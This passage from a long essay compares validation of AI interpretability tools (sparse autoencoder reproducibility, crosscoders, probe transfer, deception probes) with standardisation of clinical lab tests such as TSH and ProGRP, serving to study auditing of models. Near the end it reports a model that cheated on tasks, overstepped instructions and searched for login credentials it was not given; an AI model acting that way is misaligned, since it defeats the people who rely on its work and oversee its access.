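| | (2, 2, −1)/3 | (2, −1, 2)/3 | (−1, 2, 2)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
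| (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

No pair of entries exceeds 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries have no matching entries. Yet both span the whole space, so either can express any activation exactly. For example, the activation (3, 0, 0) is 3 times the first axis in one dictionary, and 2 times the first entry plus 2 times the second minus the third in the other.

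Sparse autoencoders are supposed to break such ties by favouring the dictionary that needs fewer active entries, and they do not allow negative strengths. The axes would be the better dictionary if most activations lay along them. If activations were spread evenly in every direction, neither dictionary would have an advantage, and the seed would determine which one the autoencoder learned.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs of the same thing in a real model. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2 and, for each feature, counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a similar one. They kept the 0.7 threshold but compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features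 were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

Individual unstable features rarely recurred, but the main directions of the space they spanned in one dictionary also described the unstable features of other dictionaries well. To check that a shared space could cause the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial 32-dimensional data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many equally good ways to divide up a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that this shows a possible cause and does not prove that every unstable feature in a real model has it.

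Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The automatic labels for unstable features mentioned substrings (pieces of words) in 39% of cases, against 11% for stable features. This is only partly reassuring for an auditor, because the things a safety audit looks for tend to be rare, and unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. Barez and colleagues likewise report that rare or context-specific features vary most between seeds.

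The GPT-2 study included a negative control, in the laboratory sense, that is particularly useful for validation. The team trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling still gave some of the resulting features high scores. But when the team repeated the training with new seeds, the share of stable features fell sharply, which revealed a problem that the plausible labels had hidden.

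A reproducible subspace could partly serve as something to measure. Two auditors with different dictionaries would agree on how much of an activation lies within it, just as the length of (3, 0, 0) is 3 in both of the dictionaries above. But they would not agree on what the individual entries mean, and people usually train a dictionary to learn those meanings.

### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

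*Position* argues that researchers should make consistency a goal and report it with a standard score, the average similarity between matched entries. Identical dictionaries would score 1, and the two dictionaries in the three-vector example would score 0.67.

Jedryszek and Crook tried to raise agreement between seeds by adding a penalty on large weights (an L2 penalty) while training TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70M. Across three seeds, the share of strictly matched features among those still in use rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also disabled about 90% of the features. In the configuration they examined most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 remained in use. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 features, and 2% of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of reproducible features rose much less than the percentage. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the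 smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary dictionary of that size for comparison.

The features that remained in the penalised dictionary seemed more useful. Steering with one produced the expected change in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary dictionary. However, the comparison excludes features without a valid explanation, which made up 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised dictionary and none of the 300 from the ordinary one.

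More training data also increases the overlap between dictionaries. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. For one common design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of strict matches rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with these smaller training sets, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the features would reappear in another dictionary.

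These figures compare a shorter run with a longer one, so they do not show how well two full-length runs would agree. They may also overstate the agreement between runs that start from different random weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the features have the same entry number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights.

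Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries converge on the same features as their training data grows, if every best solution contains the same features and certain other conditions hold. The three-vector example with evenly spread activations fails the condition about best solutions, and no amount of data would make the dictionaries converge.

A third approach is to keep only the features that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, selected the most reproducible, and briefly trained a new dictionary starting from them. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But as with scans that agree across centres, consistent dictionaries do not necessarily reflect how the model uses its activations.

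Some conclusions may not need matching dictionary entries. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve equations from physics. Its dictionaries matched poorly across seeds, with an average cosine of about 0.35, but a measure of causal localisation stayed stable across networks trained from different seeds. A validation could test whether the conclusion an auditor intends to draw is reproducible, instead of testing the entries.

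### Layers and checkpoints of one model

Each dictionary is trained on the activations of one layer at one checkpoint, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) points out that separately trained dictionaries cannot show which concepts two layers or checkpoints share. If a feature from layer 10 has no match at layer 11, the model may have stopped representing the concept, or the second dictionary may have divided the activation space differently. To tell these apart, a researcher would first need to know how often features fail to match between two dictionaries trained on layer 10, which is the equivalent of a laboratory's precision.

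Good matches can also be misleading. An earlier study used a public collection of dictionaries and reported good matches between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. The collection's makers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same random seed for every dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on this.

A crosscoder avoids the problem by training one dictionary on several sets of activations at once. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each checkpoint. If the vector is long for one checkpoint and close to zero for another, the feature belongs mainly to the first. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses this method to follow linguistic features through a model's training. A feature can also persist while its effect on the model shifts, but that is a separate problem concerning change over time.

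### How similar separately trained models are

Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that models converge. In the weak version, models learn similar algorithms but may encode them differently, while in the strong version their internal representations become alike. They find good support for the weak version in features and circuits that recur across models, but consider the evidence for the strong version fragile.

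The best-known strong claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model learned from text and another from images. Researchers test this by giving both models matching inputs, such as photographs and their captions, and comparing which inputs each model represents as similar.

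Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two features of the usual method inflate similarity scores. Larger models have longer activations, and some similarity measures rise with length even when the two models have nothing in common. Deeper models have more layers, so researchers who report the best-matching pair of layers are more likely to find a high score by chance. The remedy is to shuffle the inputs so that each photograph is paired with the wrong caption, repeat the whole calculation many times, and count only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produce.

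After this correction, the trend towards overall similarity largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. If two captions are close together in one model, the corresponding images still tend to be close in the other. The usual neighbour measure is also less prone to inflation, because with 1,000 inputs and 10 neighbours each, unrelated models would agree on about 1% of neighbours (10/999), regardless of model size.

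*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this result mixed up two questions, because the neighbour measure captures which inputs are related and the overall measures capture how far apart they are. The paper adds a measure of which inputs are related across the whole space, comparing the shortest network of links that joins all the inputs in each model. This measure also showed convergence, but the convergence weakened when the distances had to agree as well.

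Their requirement was strict, though. They give a shared link less weight the more the two models' distances differ. By their formula, a 5% difference leaves 95% of the weight at the most tolerant of three illustrative settings but less than 1% at the middle one. Many laboratory methods would fail a test that strict, and the result does not rule out agreement good enough for a particular purpose.

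Other work disagrees about the trend itself. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the original pattern, in which better language models align better with vision models, does not extend to recent models. It also finds that text and image representations overlap in coarse structure but diverge in the details. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. An exact rotation would preserve all distances, so the match must be quite loose to be consistent with the divergence that the first paper reports.

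There is now a narrow theorem too. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models of one type, trained separately on text and images, learn the same representation up to a rotation if the training pairs are two observations of the same scene. These models learn by predicting one observation's representation from the other's. The language models that safety auditors examine learn mainly by predicting the next token. The same paper found that this method needs 42 times as many training samples to align representations.

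Most of these studies compare language with vision. An auditor is more likely to want to know whether a tool tested on one language model will work on another, and comparisons between language models are more relevant to that question.

### Dictionaries trained on several language models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder jointly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two models from different companies, using 100 million pairs of activations taken where both models had read the same stretch of text. To test whether the crosscoder's shared features were really common to both models, they took a steering direction for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) that they had found in Llama without the crosscoder. They expressed this direction as a mixture of shared features, then rebuilt it from Qwen's versions of those features.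 Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic in a very similar way.

The same crosscoder found features that seemed to exist in only one model. Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and this feature controlled whether the model censored sensitive topics. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. So the premise seems right for some targets, since a probe for the Qwen feature might have nothing to detect in Llama.

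Crosscoders are biased toward finding shared features, because training rewards features that help to reconstruct both models. In artificial data with known concepts, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that crosscoders learned concepts exclusive to one model later than shared ones. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model to counteract this, which recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. No ground truth exists for real models, so they had to rely on indirect checks there. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) also concludes that the standard method overestimates shared structure when the models' activations differ substantially.

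*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive attempt at a common dictionary. It trained one on four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Because training had pushed the models toward the same entries, the team also selected each model's entries separately. Of the 128 entries selected per model for a token, about 59 were common to all four.

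The labels transferred fairly well. When a label was clear for at least one model, its average clarity score across all four was 0.85, compared with 0.98 for labels tested only on models where they were already clear. But only about 17% of the labels were clear enough to enter this comparison. The entries' effects transferred less well. Scores for how strongly an entry was tied to the model's input had an average correlation between models of 0.52, and the scores for output had one of 0.48. Ognev and colleagues conclude that two models can activate the same entry in similar contexts and still use the information differently.

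They also attached models that had played no part in the original training, including one released after the dictionary was finished. The shared dictionary reconstructed the new model's activations as well as the model's own dictionary did, but this is limited evidence because the new model received its own newly trained encoder and decoder. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier joint dictionaries, in which the models share only the numbering of the entries and each keeps its own version of every concept. The attached models also activated the same numbered entries on much the same text as the original four, which is stronger evidence.

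A shared numbering may be enough for validation. Two glucose analysers can use different chemistry and separate calibrations and still report the same quantity. A per-model encoder plays a similar role, as long as somebody checks it for each new model. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) reports that feature spaces stay similar across language models of different sizes, but the studies so far cover small and medium-sized open models and no frontier models.

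### Defining the target outside the model

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by defining the target without reference to any model's internals. For example, a company can write down what counts as a harmful request, have people label several thousand requests accordingly, and train a separate probe on each model. The quantity of interest is whether a request meets the written definition, so nobody needs to show that the models share a feature, and the probes may read completely different directions. The company can measure each probe's sensitivity and specificity against the same labelled requests, which act as the reference material.

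Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness, using questions with true and false answers, and sentiment, using positive and negative reviews. Both targets also have external labels, but the study did not test harmful requests. They used models from three families, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For each pair of models, they fitted a linear map on neutral text, without the labels, and used it to transfer a probe from one model to the other. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if that probe had an AUC of 0.90, the transferred one would have an AUC between 0.82 and 0.86.

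This is good evidence that the models hold some of the same information in corresponding places. It does not prove that they share a concept of truth, since two models could respond to the same superficial cue in the answers. And even within one model, an external label does not pick out a single direction. Sadeghi and Becker compared a family of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, Σ describes how activations vary within a class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a setting. With a small λ, the formula plays down directions in which examples of the same class vary widely. With a very large λ, it gives the plain difference between the averages. For truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the direction that steered best lay closer to the plain difference than the direction that detected best. So a developer who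 validates a direction for detection has not validated it for steering. The steering effect also transferred less completely than detection in 11 of 12 comparisons between models, although by the criteria set in advance nine of the 12 were inconclusive.

An external definition has its own problems. People disagree about borderline requests, and no probe can be validated more finely than its labels. The definition also covers only the request, so a probe that detects harmful requests perfectly may show nothing about whether the model recognises them as harmful. That doesn't matter for a filter, but a filter may not need the model's activations, since another program could read the text. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which tools that read activations predicted models' behaviour no better than transcripts alone. Developers should include a text-only method in the comparison.

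A model's later behaviour can also supply the reference value. At the end of a line of verse, the verbaliser described a rabbit, and anyone could check that prediction by reading the next line. Both kinds of external definition make it possible to use supervised methods such as probes, which Barez and colleagues recommend when the concept is known in advance.

The approach fails for beliefs a model does not state. Sadeghi and Becker's experiment shows that the difficulty already arises with factual questions. For each of 4,000 questions, they collected the model's most likely answer and five sampled ones. They trained a probe, read before the model began to answer, to predict whether any of the six would be correct. This target is well defined and based on later behaviour, but they stress that the labels record whether a correct answer is reachable with this way of sampling, not whether the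 model knows the fact.

Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models towards "unknown". This raised the share of questions the models declined to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points where their wrong answers had been inconsistent, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had given the same wrong answer at least four times out of five. The direction is evidently related to uncertainty. But a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer might believe it or might be hiding the right one, and the labels would be the same in both cases.

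Truth labels do not help either, because they record what is true in the world and match a model's beliefs only where the model is right. A researcher could ask the same question in a setting where the model has no reason to conceal anything, and use that answer as the label for the setting where it does. This assumes that the model has a single belief that stays the same in both settings, which contradicts part of the first premise. Models with planted behaviours contain a known secret, but a model that developed a secret by itself might represent it differently.

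Natarajan and colleagues trained their deception probes using labels taken from the instructions to pretend, so an auditor can validate the probes' scores as a measure of instructed pretence. An auditor who treats a high score as a sign that a model privately disbelieves its answer is assuming that instructed pretence and private disbelief look alike inside the model, and no set of instructions can test that assumption.

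## Laboratory tests whose analyte has no single definition

The first premise contrasts interpretability with laboratories that know exactly what they are measuring, as they do for glucose. But doctors also rely every day on tests that measure mixtures of related molecules, or quantities defined only by a procedure chemists agreed on.

### Molecules that come in several forms

Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) is a protein that the pituitary gland releases to make the thyroid work harder, so a high level usually means that the thyroid is failing. TSH molecules vary in how many sugar chains they carry. Wide and Eriksson (2021), in *Thyrotropin N-glycosylation and Glycan Composition in Severe Primary Hypothyroidism*, distinguished a form with two chains from a form with three. The two-chain form made up about 51% of the hormone in healthy younger women and 63% in younger women with severe,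 untreated thyroid failure. The sugars at the ends of the chains also differed, in a pattern that favours a longer life in the blood but lower potency at the target cells.

"The amount of TSH" could therefore mean the number of molecules or their combined effect on the thyroid, and disease changes the relation between the two. Hospitals measure TSH with immunoassays, which use antibodies to capture the protein. These tests seem mostly to count molecules, regardless of which sugars are attached. When Wide and Eriksson used an enzyme to remove one of the end sugars, their immunoassay gave much the same result as before.

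Working for a committee of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC), Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *A Progress Report of the IFCC Committee* (2014). They compared 14 TSH assays on blood from patients with a wide range of thyroid conditions, and each assay's results correlated with the overall average at 0.995 or higher. If the antibodies had differed in how they responded to the forms of TSH found in disease, the assays' results should have disagreed for particular patients. But the correlation cannot rule out that all the antibodies bind the same forms more strongly, and *TSH Isoforms*, a case report, cites earlier work in which certain sugars increased antibody binding.

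Cardiac troponin I, a heart muscle protein that leaks into the blood during a heart attack, also circulates in several forms. Several manufacturers make tests for it, and the results differ. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2014), in *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement*, found that one assay's results were about 1.6 times another's on the same patients' blood. Results for the related protein troponin T were comparable at the time because a single manufacturer made all of those tests. Similarly, auditors would agree if they all bought their deception probe from one company.

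### Quantities that a procedure defines

Damaged liver cells leak an enzyme called alanine aminotransferase (ALT). Laboratories usually report its activity, which is how fast the sample converts a supplied chemical under set conditions. The rate changes with temperature and acidity, and no one rate is the true one. ALT activity is therefore a method-defined measurand, a quantity defined only by a specified measurement procedure.

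Laboratories still compare results from these tests. Thienpont and colleagues list enzymes, along with blood fats and creatinine, as typical examples of internationally standardised tests. For enzymes, the laboratories had to agree on a procedure rather than discover a value.

AI developers could treat a deception score in the same way. They could standardize the statements, the instructions, the rule for choosing a layer and the training method, and report the output as a score under that protocol. Scores from different teams would then be comparable in the sense that ALT results are. But ALT is useful because high values are associated with liver damage, which doctors can confirm by other means. A deception score would need similar evidence linking it to something outside the protocol, such as what the model later does.

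### Two valid results for ProGRP

Pro-gastrin-releasing peptide (ProGRP) is a protein fragment that doctors use as a marker of small cell lung cancer. *From Method-Defined Signals to Reference Measurement Procedures* (Coradduzza, Azara and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of efforts to measure it, in which laboratories obtained precise results that do not match.

Most laboratories measure ProGRP with an immunoassay. The antibody binds to one small site on the protein, called an epitope, so the signal depends on how much material in the sample has that site exposed. ProGRP circulates in several forms, and an antibody may bind to some more strongly than others. The result combines the signals from these forms, and nobody knows exactly which molecules contribute to it.

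Mass spectrometry identifies molecules by their mass. Chemists first use an enzyme to cut the proteins at predictable points, then measure the amount of one of the pieces. Early methods measured a piece common to all forms of ProGRP, which gave their total amount. Chemists later measured a separate piece for each of three isoforms (versions with different amino acid sequences) and found that the proportions of the isoforms vary between patients.

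The most recent method in the review has a within-day coefficient of variation of 4 to 6%, but its results differ from those of an immunoassay by about 30 to 50%. Coradduzza and colleagues conclude that both methods give analytically valid results, but for different quantities.

Suppose patient A has 80 units of one form of an analyte and 20 of another, while patient B has 40 and 60. A method that measures a piece common to both forms gives 100 for each patient. A method using an antibody that binds the second form half as well as the first gives 90 for A and 70 for B. Both methods work as designed, but no single conversion factor will turn one set of results into the other.

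A gap of 30 to 50% does not prove this explanation, because a calibration error or losses during preparation could produce the same gap. In at least one of the reviewed methods, the chemists added their labelled standard only after cutting up the protein, so it could not correct for earlier losses. Errors like these would tend to shift every patient's result by a similar proportion. If the methods measure different quantities, the ratio between their results should vary with each patient's mix of forms, so comparing the ratios across patients would help to distinguish the explanations.

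Mass spectrometry usually measures the concentration of a particular piece of ProGRP released under stated conditions, so the method partly defines the measurand. It therefore does not give a single true amount of ProGRP either. Coradduzza and colleagues want a reference procedure based on the intact protein. For now, ProGRP has no formally agreed measurand, no commutable reference material and no validated reference procedure.

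Doctors use the test anyway, with decision limits specific to the immunoassays. Mass spectrometry would need its own limits, based on the outcomes of patients with given results. The reviewed mass spectrometry methods also cannot yet reliably quantify concentrations below about 300 picograms per millilitre, and most healthy people have less than 100.

### Agreement with and without a reference

Laboratories have two ways of making results comparable. Li and Plebani (2026) explain in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* that standardisation links results to a common reference through reference materials and procedures of higher accuracy. Harmonisation is meant to make methods agree with each other when no complete reference system exists.

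The IFCC committee has a reference procedure based on mass spectrometry for free thyroxine, the part of a thyroid hormone that is not attached to proteins in the blood. It has no reference procedure for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), so it uses an average of the assays' results instead.

In *Evaluation of the Current State of Thyroid Hormone Testing in Human Serum*, Ribera, Sugahara and colleagues (2025) tested TSH and free thyroxine assays on serum from 40 donors. The TSH results differed from the average of all the laboratories by a median of −1.2%. The free thyroxine immunoassays all gave lower results than the reference procedure, by a median of 20.3%. The first figure measures agreement among laboratories and the second measures error against a reference, so together they don't show that TSH testing is more accurate. If Ribera and colleagues had compared the thyroxine immunoassays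 only with their own average, their shared shortfall would not have appeared. Nobody can tell whether the TSH assays share such an error.

### How manufacturers harmonised TSH tests

*Harmonization of Serum Thyroid-Stimulating Hormone Measurements* (Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues, 2017) describes the fourth round of the committee's work on TSH. The committee gathered 101 serum samples, partly through thyroid clinics in Belgium, Japan and Australia, with TSH levels from almost zero to nearly 200 milli-international units per litre (mIU/L). Each sample was large enough to divide into small frozen portions, so 14 manufacturers could all measure the same serum.

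Each manufacturer measured every sample once on each of two days. It also measured its master calibrators, the materials it uses to set the values of the calibrators it sells. The committee then estimated a target value for each sample, using a statistical model that limits the influence of outlying results. It based the targets on four of the assays after finding that targets from a group of 11 differed by only 0.6% on average. The manufacturers then gave their master calibrators new values to bring their results for the patients' samples into line with the targets.

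Between 0.5 and 5 mIU/L, the coefficient of variation between the assays' averages fell from 9.5% to 4.2%. Some improvement was inevitable because the manufacturers had adjusted their assays to those same samples. A stricter test, at least six months later, used blood from 120 other people. By then, 12 of the 14 manufacturers were using new batches of reagents. The new calibration still reduced the variation from 11.9% to 4.8%.

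In a simplified, invented example with three methods, a committee takes the mean of the three results for each of patients 1 to 3 as the target. It then gives each method one correction factor (1.25 for method A, 1 for B and 0.83 for C) before patient 4 arrives.

| Patient | Method A | Method B | Method C | Target | A, B and C after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
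| 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 10.0, 10.0, 10.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.4 | none | 4.0, 4.0, 2.0 |

The methods now agree exactly on the first three patients, but they could all be wrong. If the true values were 2.5, 6.25 and 12.5, every rescaled result for these patients would be 20% too low, and a reader could not tell from the table.

Patient 4 has a form of the hormone that method C's antibody binds only half as well, so the correction that worked for the other patients fails. *Instability of harmonized thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays in clinical practice* (2023) looked for such cases by comparing four harmonised assays in 431 patients, and identified the patients with statistically significant deviations.

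Harmonisation also covers only the kinds of patient in the panel. In the 2014 round, the committee left out pregnant women and people with severe illnesses unrelated to the thyroid, because some immunoassays have known flaws in these groups. Ribera and colleagues included one sample from a pregnant woman in their free thyroxine comparison. The immunoassays' median bias was −1.9% for this sample, against −20.3% for the other donors. A correction that removed the usual 20.3% shortfall would make this woman's result about 23% too high. However, this is only one sample, and its low concentration may explain part of the difference, because the immunoassays' shortfall tends to be smaller at low concentrations.

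Agreement also doesn't show that the tests measure the quantity a doctor cares about. If the antibodies ignore the sugars on TSH, all the assays will agree on how many TSH molecules a patient with thyroid failure has, and all will overstate the hormone's effect relative to a healthy person's. This hardly matters for diagnosis, because TSH levels in severe thyroid failure can be a hundred times normal.

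The committee could rescale the TSH assays successfully because the assays already ranked patients in nearly the same order. In *Percentile transformation and recalibration functions allow harmonization of thyroid-stimulating hormone*, Padoan, Clerico and colleagues used a method that does not need shared samples. They aligned the percentiles of 125,419 TSH results from seven laboratories, so that a result at the 90th percentile in one laboratory corresponds to the 90th percentile in another. This is reasonable if the laboratories have similar patients and are known to be measuring the same hormone. The alignment itself does not show that they are, because percentiles can be aligned for any two quantities, even unrelated ones such as TSH level and shoe size. Likewise, matching the score distributions of two deception probes puts them on a common scale but does not show that they measure the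 same thing.

### Control samples that do not behave like patients' samples

The committee used patients' serum because manufactured materials can give misleading results. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs*, explain that commutability always concerns a pair of methods. If method B gives results 20% above method A's on patients' blood, it should do the same on a commutable material. A material can be commutable for one pair but not another. If a manufacturer calibrates a method with a non-commutable material, the method's results for patients may agree less well with those of other methods than before.

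The official reference material for TSH, a freeze-dried extract of human pituitary glands, defines the unit in which laboratories report TSH. The leaflet supplied with it, NIBSC's *Thyroid-Stimulating Hormone, Human, Pituitary (4th WHO International Standard)* (2023), warns that the material is not fully commutable with patients' samples in all immunoassays and refers users to the IFCC committee's serum panel. *Standardisation and harmonisation of thyroid-stimulating hormone measurements* (2024) calls the panel a critical resource but notes that only limited numbers are available.

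In *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran 29 patients' sera and two commercial control materials on eight TSH assays, using one assay as the comparison for the other seven. Systematic biases between the methods ranged from about −14% to 10%, while biases caused by the control materials' lack of commutability ranged from about −42% to 12%. At the extreme, a laboratory that agreed with the comparison assay on every patient would report 5.8 for a control sample expected to give 10, and the organisers of an external quality assessment scheme might tell it to correct a fault it did not have.

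For troponin I, the distortion can be much larger. In the 2014 study, Zhang and colleagues found that the Abbott assay's results were about 18% higher than the Beckman assay's on patients' blood, but 12 times as high on one commercial control sample (6.87 against 0.57 nanograms per millilitre). One assay could not detect the troponin in serum from pigs with induced heart attacks. Purified human troponin was commutable for only two of the six pairs of assays, while pooled serum from patients was commutable for all six. They made the pooled serum from the leftovers of 120 samples, collected over about two months, which yielded roughly 200 millilitres.

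An imperfect material can still be useful if somebody has measured its bias. After Zhang and colleagues corrected for the TSH material's biases, the control results showed much the same pattern as the patients' results, with the Roche assay highest and the Abbott assay lowest. But they tested only two concentrations, and the comparison assay was itself an immunoassay.

### What could take the place of serum and chemistry

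A laboratory test can evidently be useful without a stable analyte that has a single definition. But laboratories can divide, store and share serum, and chemistry limits what the analyte can be.

Within one model, stored activations are better than serum in some respects. Researchers can make as many identical copies as they need, and the copies do not deteriorate. A probe, a sparse autoencoder and a verbaliser built for the same layer can all take the same file as input. A company that keeps its model private would have to release the activations or run outsiders' tools itself.

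The text is the only thing researchers can share between models. Giving two models the same transcript is more like giving two patients the same sugary drink and testing each one's blood than like sending one tube of blood to two laboratories. If the results differ, the cause may be the tools or the models.

Researchers could also test commutability without knowing true values. They would run two tools on natural transcripts, work out how the two sets of scores relate, and check whether scores on the test cases follow the same relation. The check would work for instructed pretence as well as for planted-behaviour models. If the test cases fell far outside the natural pattern, good performance on them would be weak evidence of good performance in ordinary use.

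Suitable natural cases are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues knew that their patients' sera contained TSH, in amounts that varied a thousandfold. Nobody can yet assemble natural transcripts with a comparable range of deception. The scores would probably also be only loosely related to each other. Linsinger and colleagues point out that if patients' results are widely scattered, almost any material will pass a common statistical test.

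Chemical knowledge is harder to replace in interpretability. Experts have not agreed what a ProGRP test should measure, but they know the isoforms' amino acid sequences and can predict where the enzyme will cut them. They can also make a labelled copy of a piece and check how the instrument responds to it. This knowledge limits "ProGRP" to a short list of possible meanings. "Deception" might refer to an intention to mislead, to playing a role, or to awareness that a statement is false, but no theory shows that this list is complete or that a model represents each item separately. Although researchers with access to a model can read every number in it, which no doctor can do with a patient, the numbers are not already grouped into units comparable to chemical substances.

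Written definitions and labelled examples can partly specify what a tool should measure when the target is observable, such as whether a request is harmful. Li and Plebani, writing about machine learning in medical laboratories, caution that even a carefully curated dataset is not a certified reference material, because it does not pass on assigned values through a chain of calibrations. Labels can therefore support a yes-or-no answer, but not a claim that one model is twice as deceptive as another.

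## Targets that change as models are trained and scaled

The recalibrated TSH tests still agreed at least six months later, partly because human blood had not changed. Language models change much faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and the company released version 5.2 on 9 November, ten weeks later. According to the second premise, error figures from one version can't be used to estimate errors on the next.

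Updating a model can make a tool's readings unreliable in two ways. The model may start to represent or use the target differently, much as severe thyroid failure changes the sugars on TSH. Or the target may stay the same while its surroundings change, for example because the activations become larger overall or a new architecture processes them in a different order. Chemists call interference from the surroundings a matrix effect. Developers can often recalibrate a tool for new surroundings, but if the target itself has changed, they have to reconsider what the readings mean.

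### Telling a stale tool from a changed target

Researchers can help tell the two cases apart by applying the old probe, unchanged, to the new version of the model and also training a new probe on that version. If only the old probe does badly, the information is still present and the old probe is reading the wrong direction.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares a frozen probe with probes refitted at successive checkpoints of a model that was learning to code by reinforcement learning. The model read a list pairing names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and had to recall the task for one name. The probes were used to predict the right task from the model's activations. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the run, while the refitted probes' accuracy fell only to 0.792.

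Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest could be lost information, or information that a linear probe can no longer read. This remaining decline is also uncertain, because the refitted probe showed no detectable trend in another measurement during code training.

### Features that keep their labels and change their effects

The main evidence of changing targets in a frontier model comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026. Anthropic tested how post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had changed the model's misbehaviour. Its researchers cut off transcripts of misbehaviour just before the bad action and had both the pretrained and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the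 pretrained one, but was somewhat less deceptive and destructive.

The researchers then tried to trace these differences to sparse autoencoder features, with little success. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a rise or fall in a feature's strength could not by itself explain the new behaviour. Searching the training data for key phrases from the behaviour sometimes worked better.

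A feature like this could badly mislead an auditor. Its label would still fit the texts that activate it, and its strength might look normal, but its effect on behaviour would no longer match earlier measurements.

Anthropic gives no figures for how many features changed or by how much. Part of the change may have come from the method, because the researchers trained their dictionary on a single snapshot of the model and it may have fitted other snapshots less well. A feature's effect can also depend on how strongly it is active. In one transcript, the model was searching for login credentials it had not been given. Moderately amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model stop and refuse, while steering the opposite way made it pursue the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification of such features increased the misbehaviour and stronger amplification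 reduced it. A feature could therefore seem to reverse its effect because post-training had changed its baseline activity.

Features can also start responding to different inputs. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on six base models (models before post-training) and applied them to the chat versions. The text and the model usually change together, but they measured the effect of each separately. Switching from pretraining text to chat text on the same model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model on the same text added only 2 to 3%, so most of the increase came from the new text.

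The dictionaries carried over well when measured by reconstruction. But on the 13 to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially, only 10 to 50% of the features active in at least one model were active in both.

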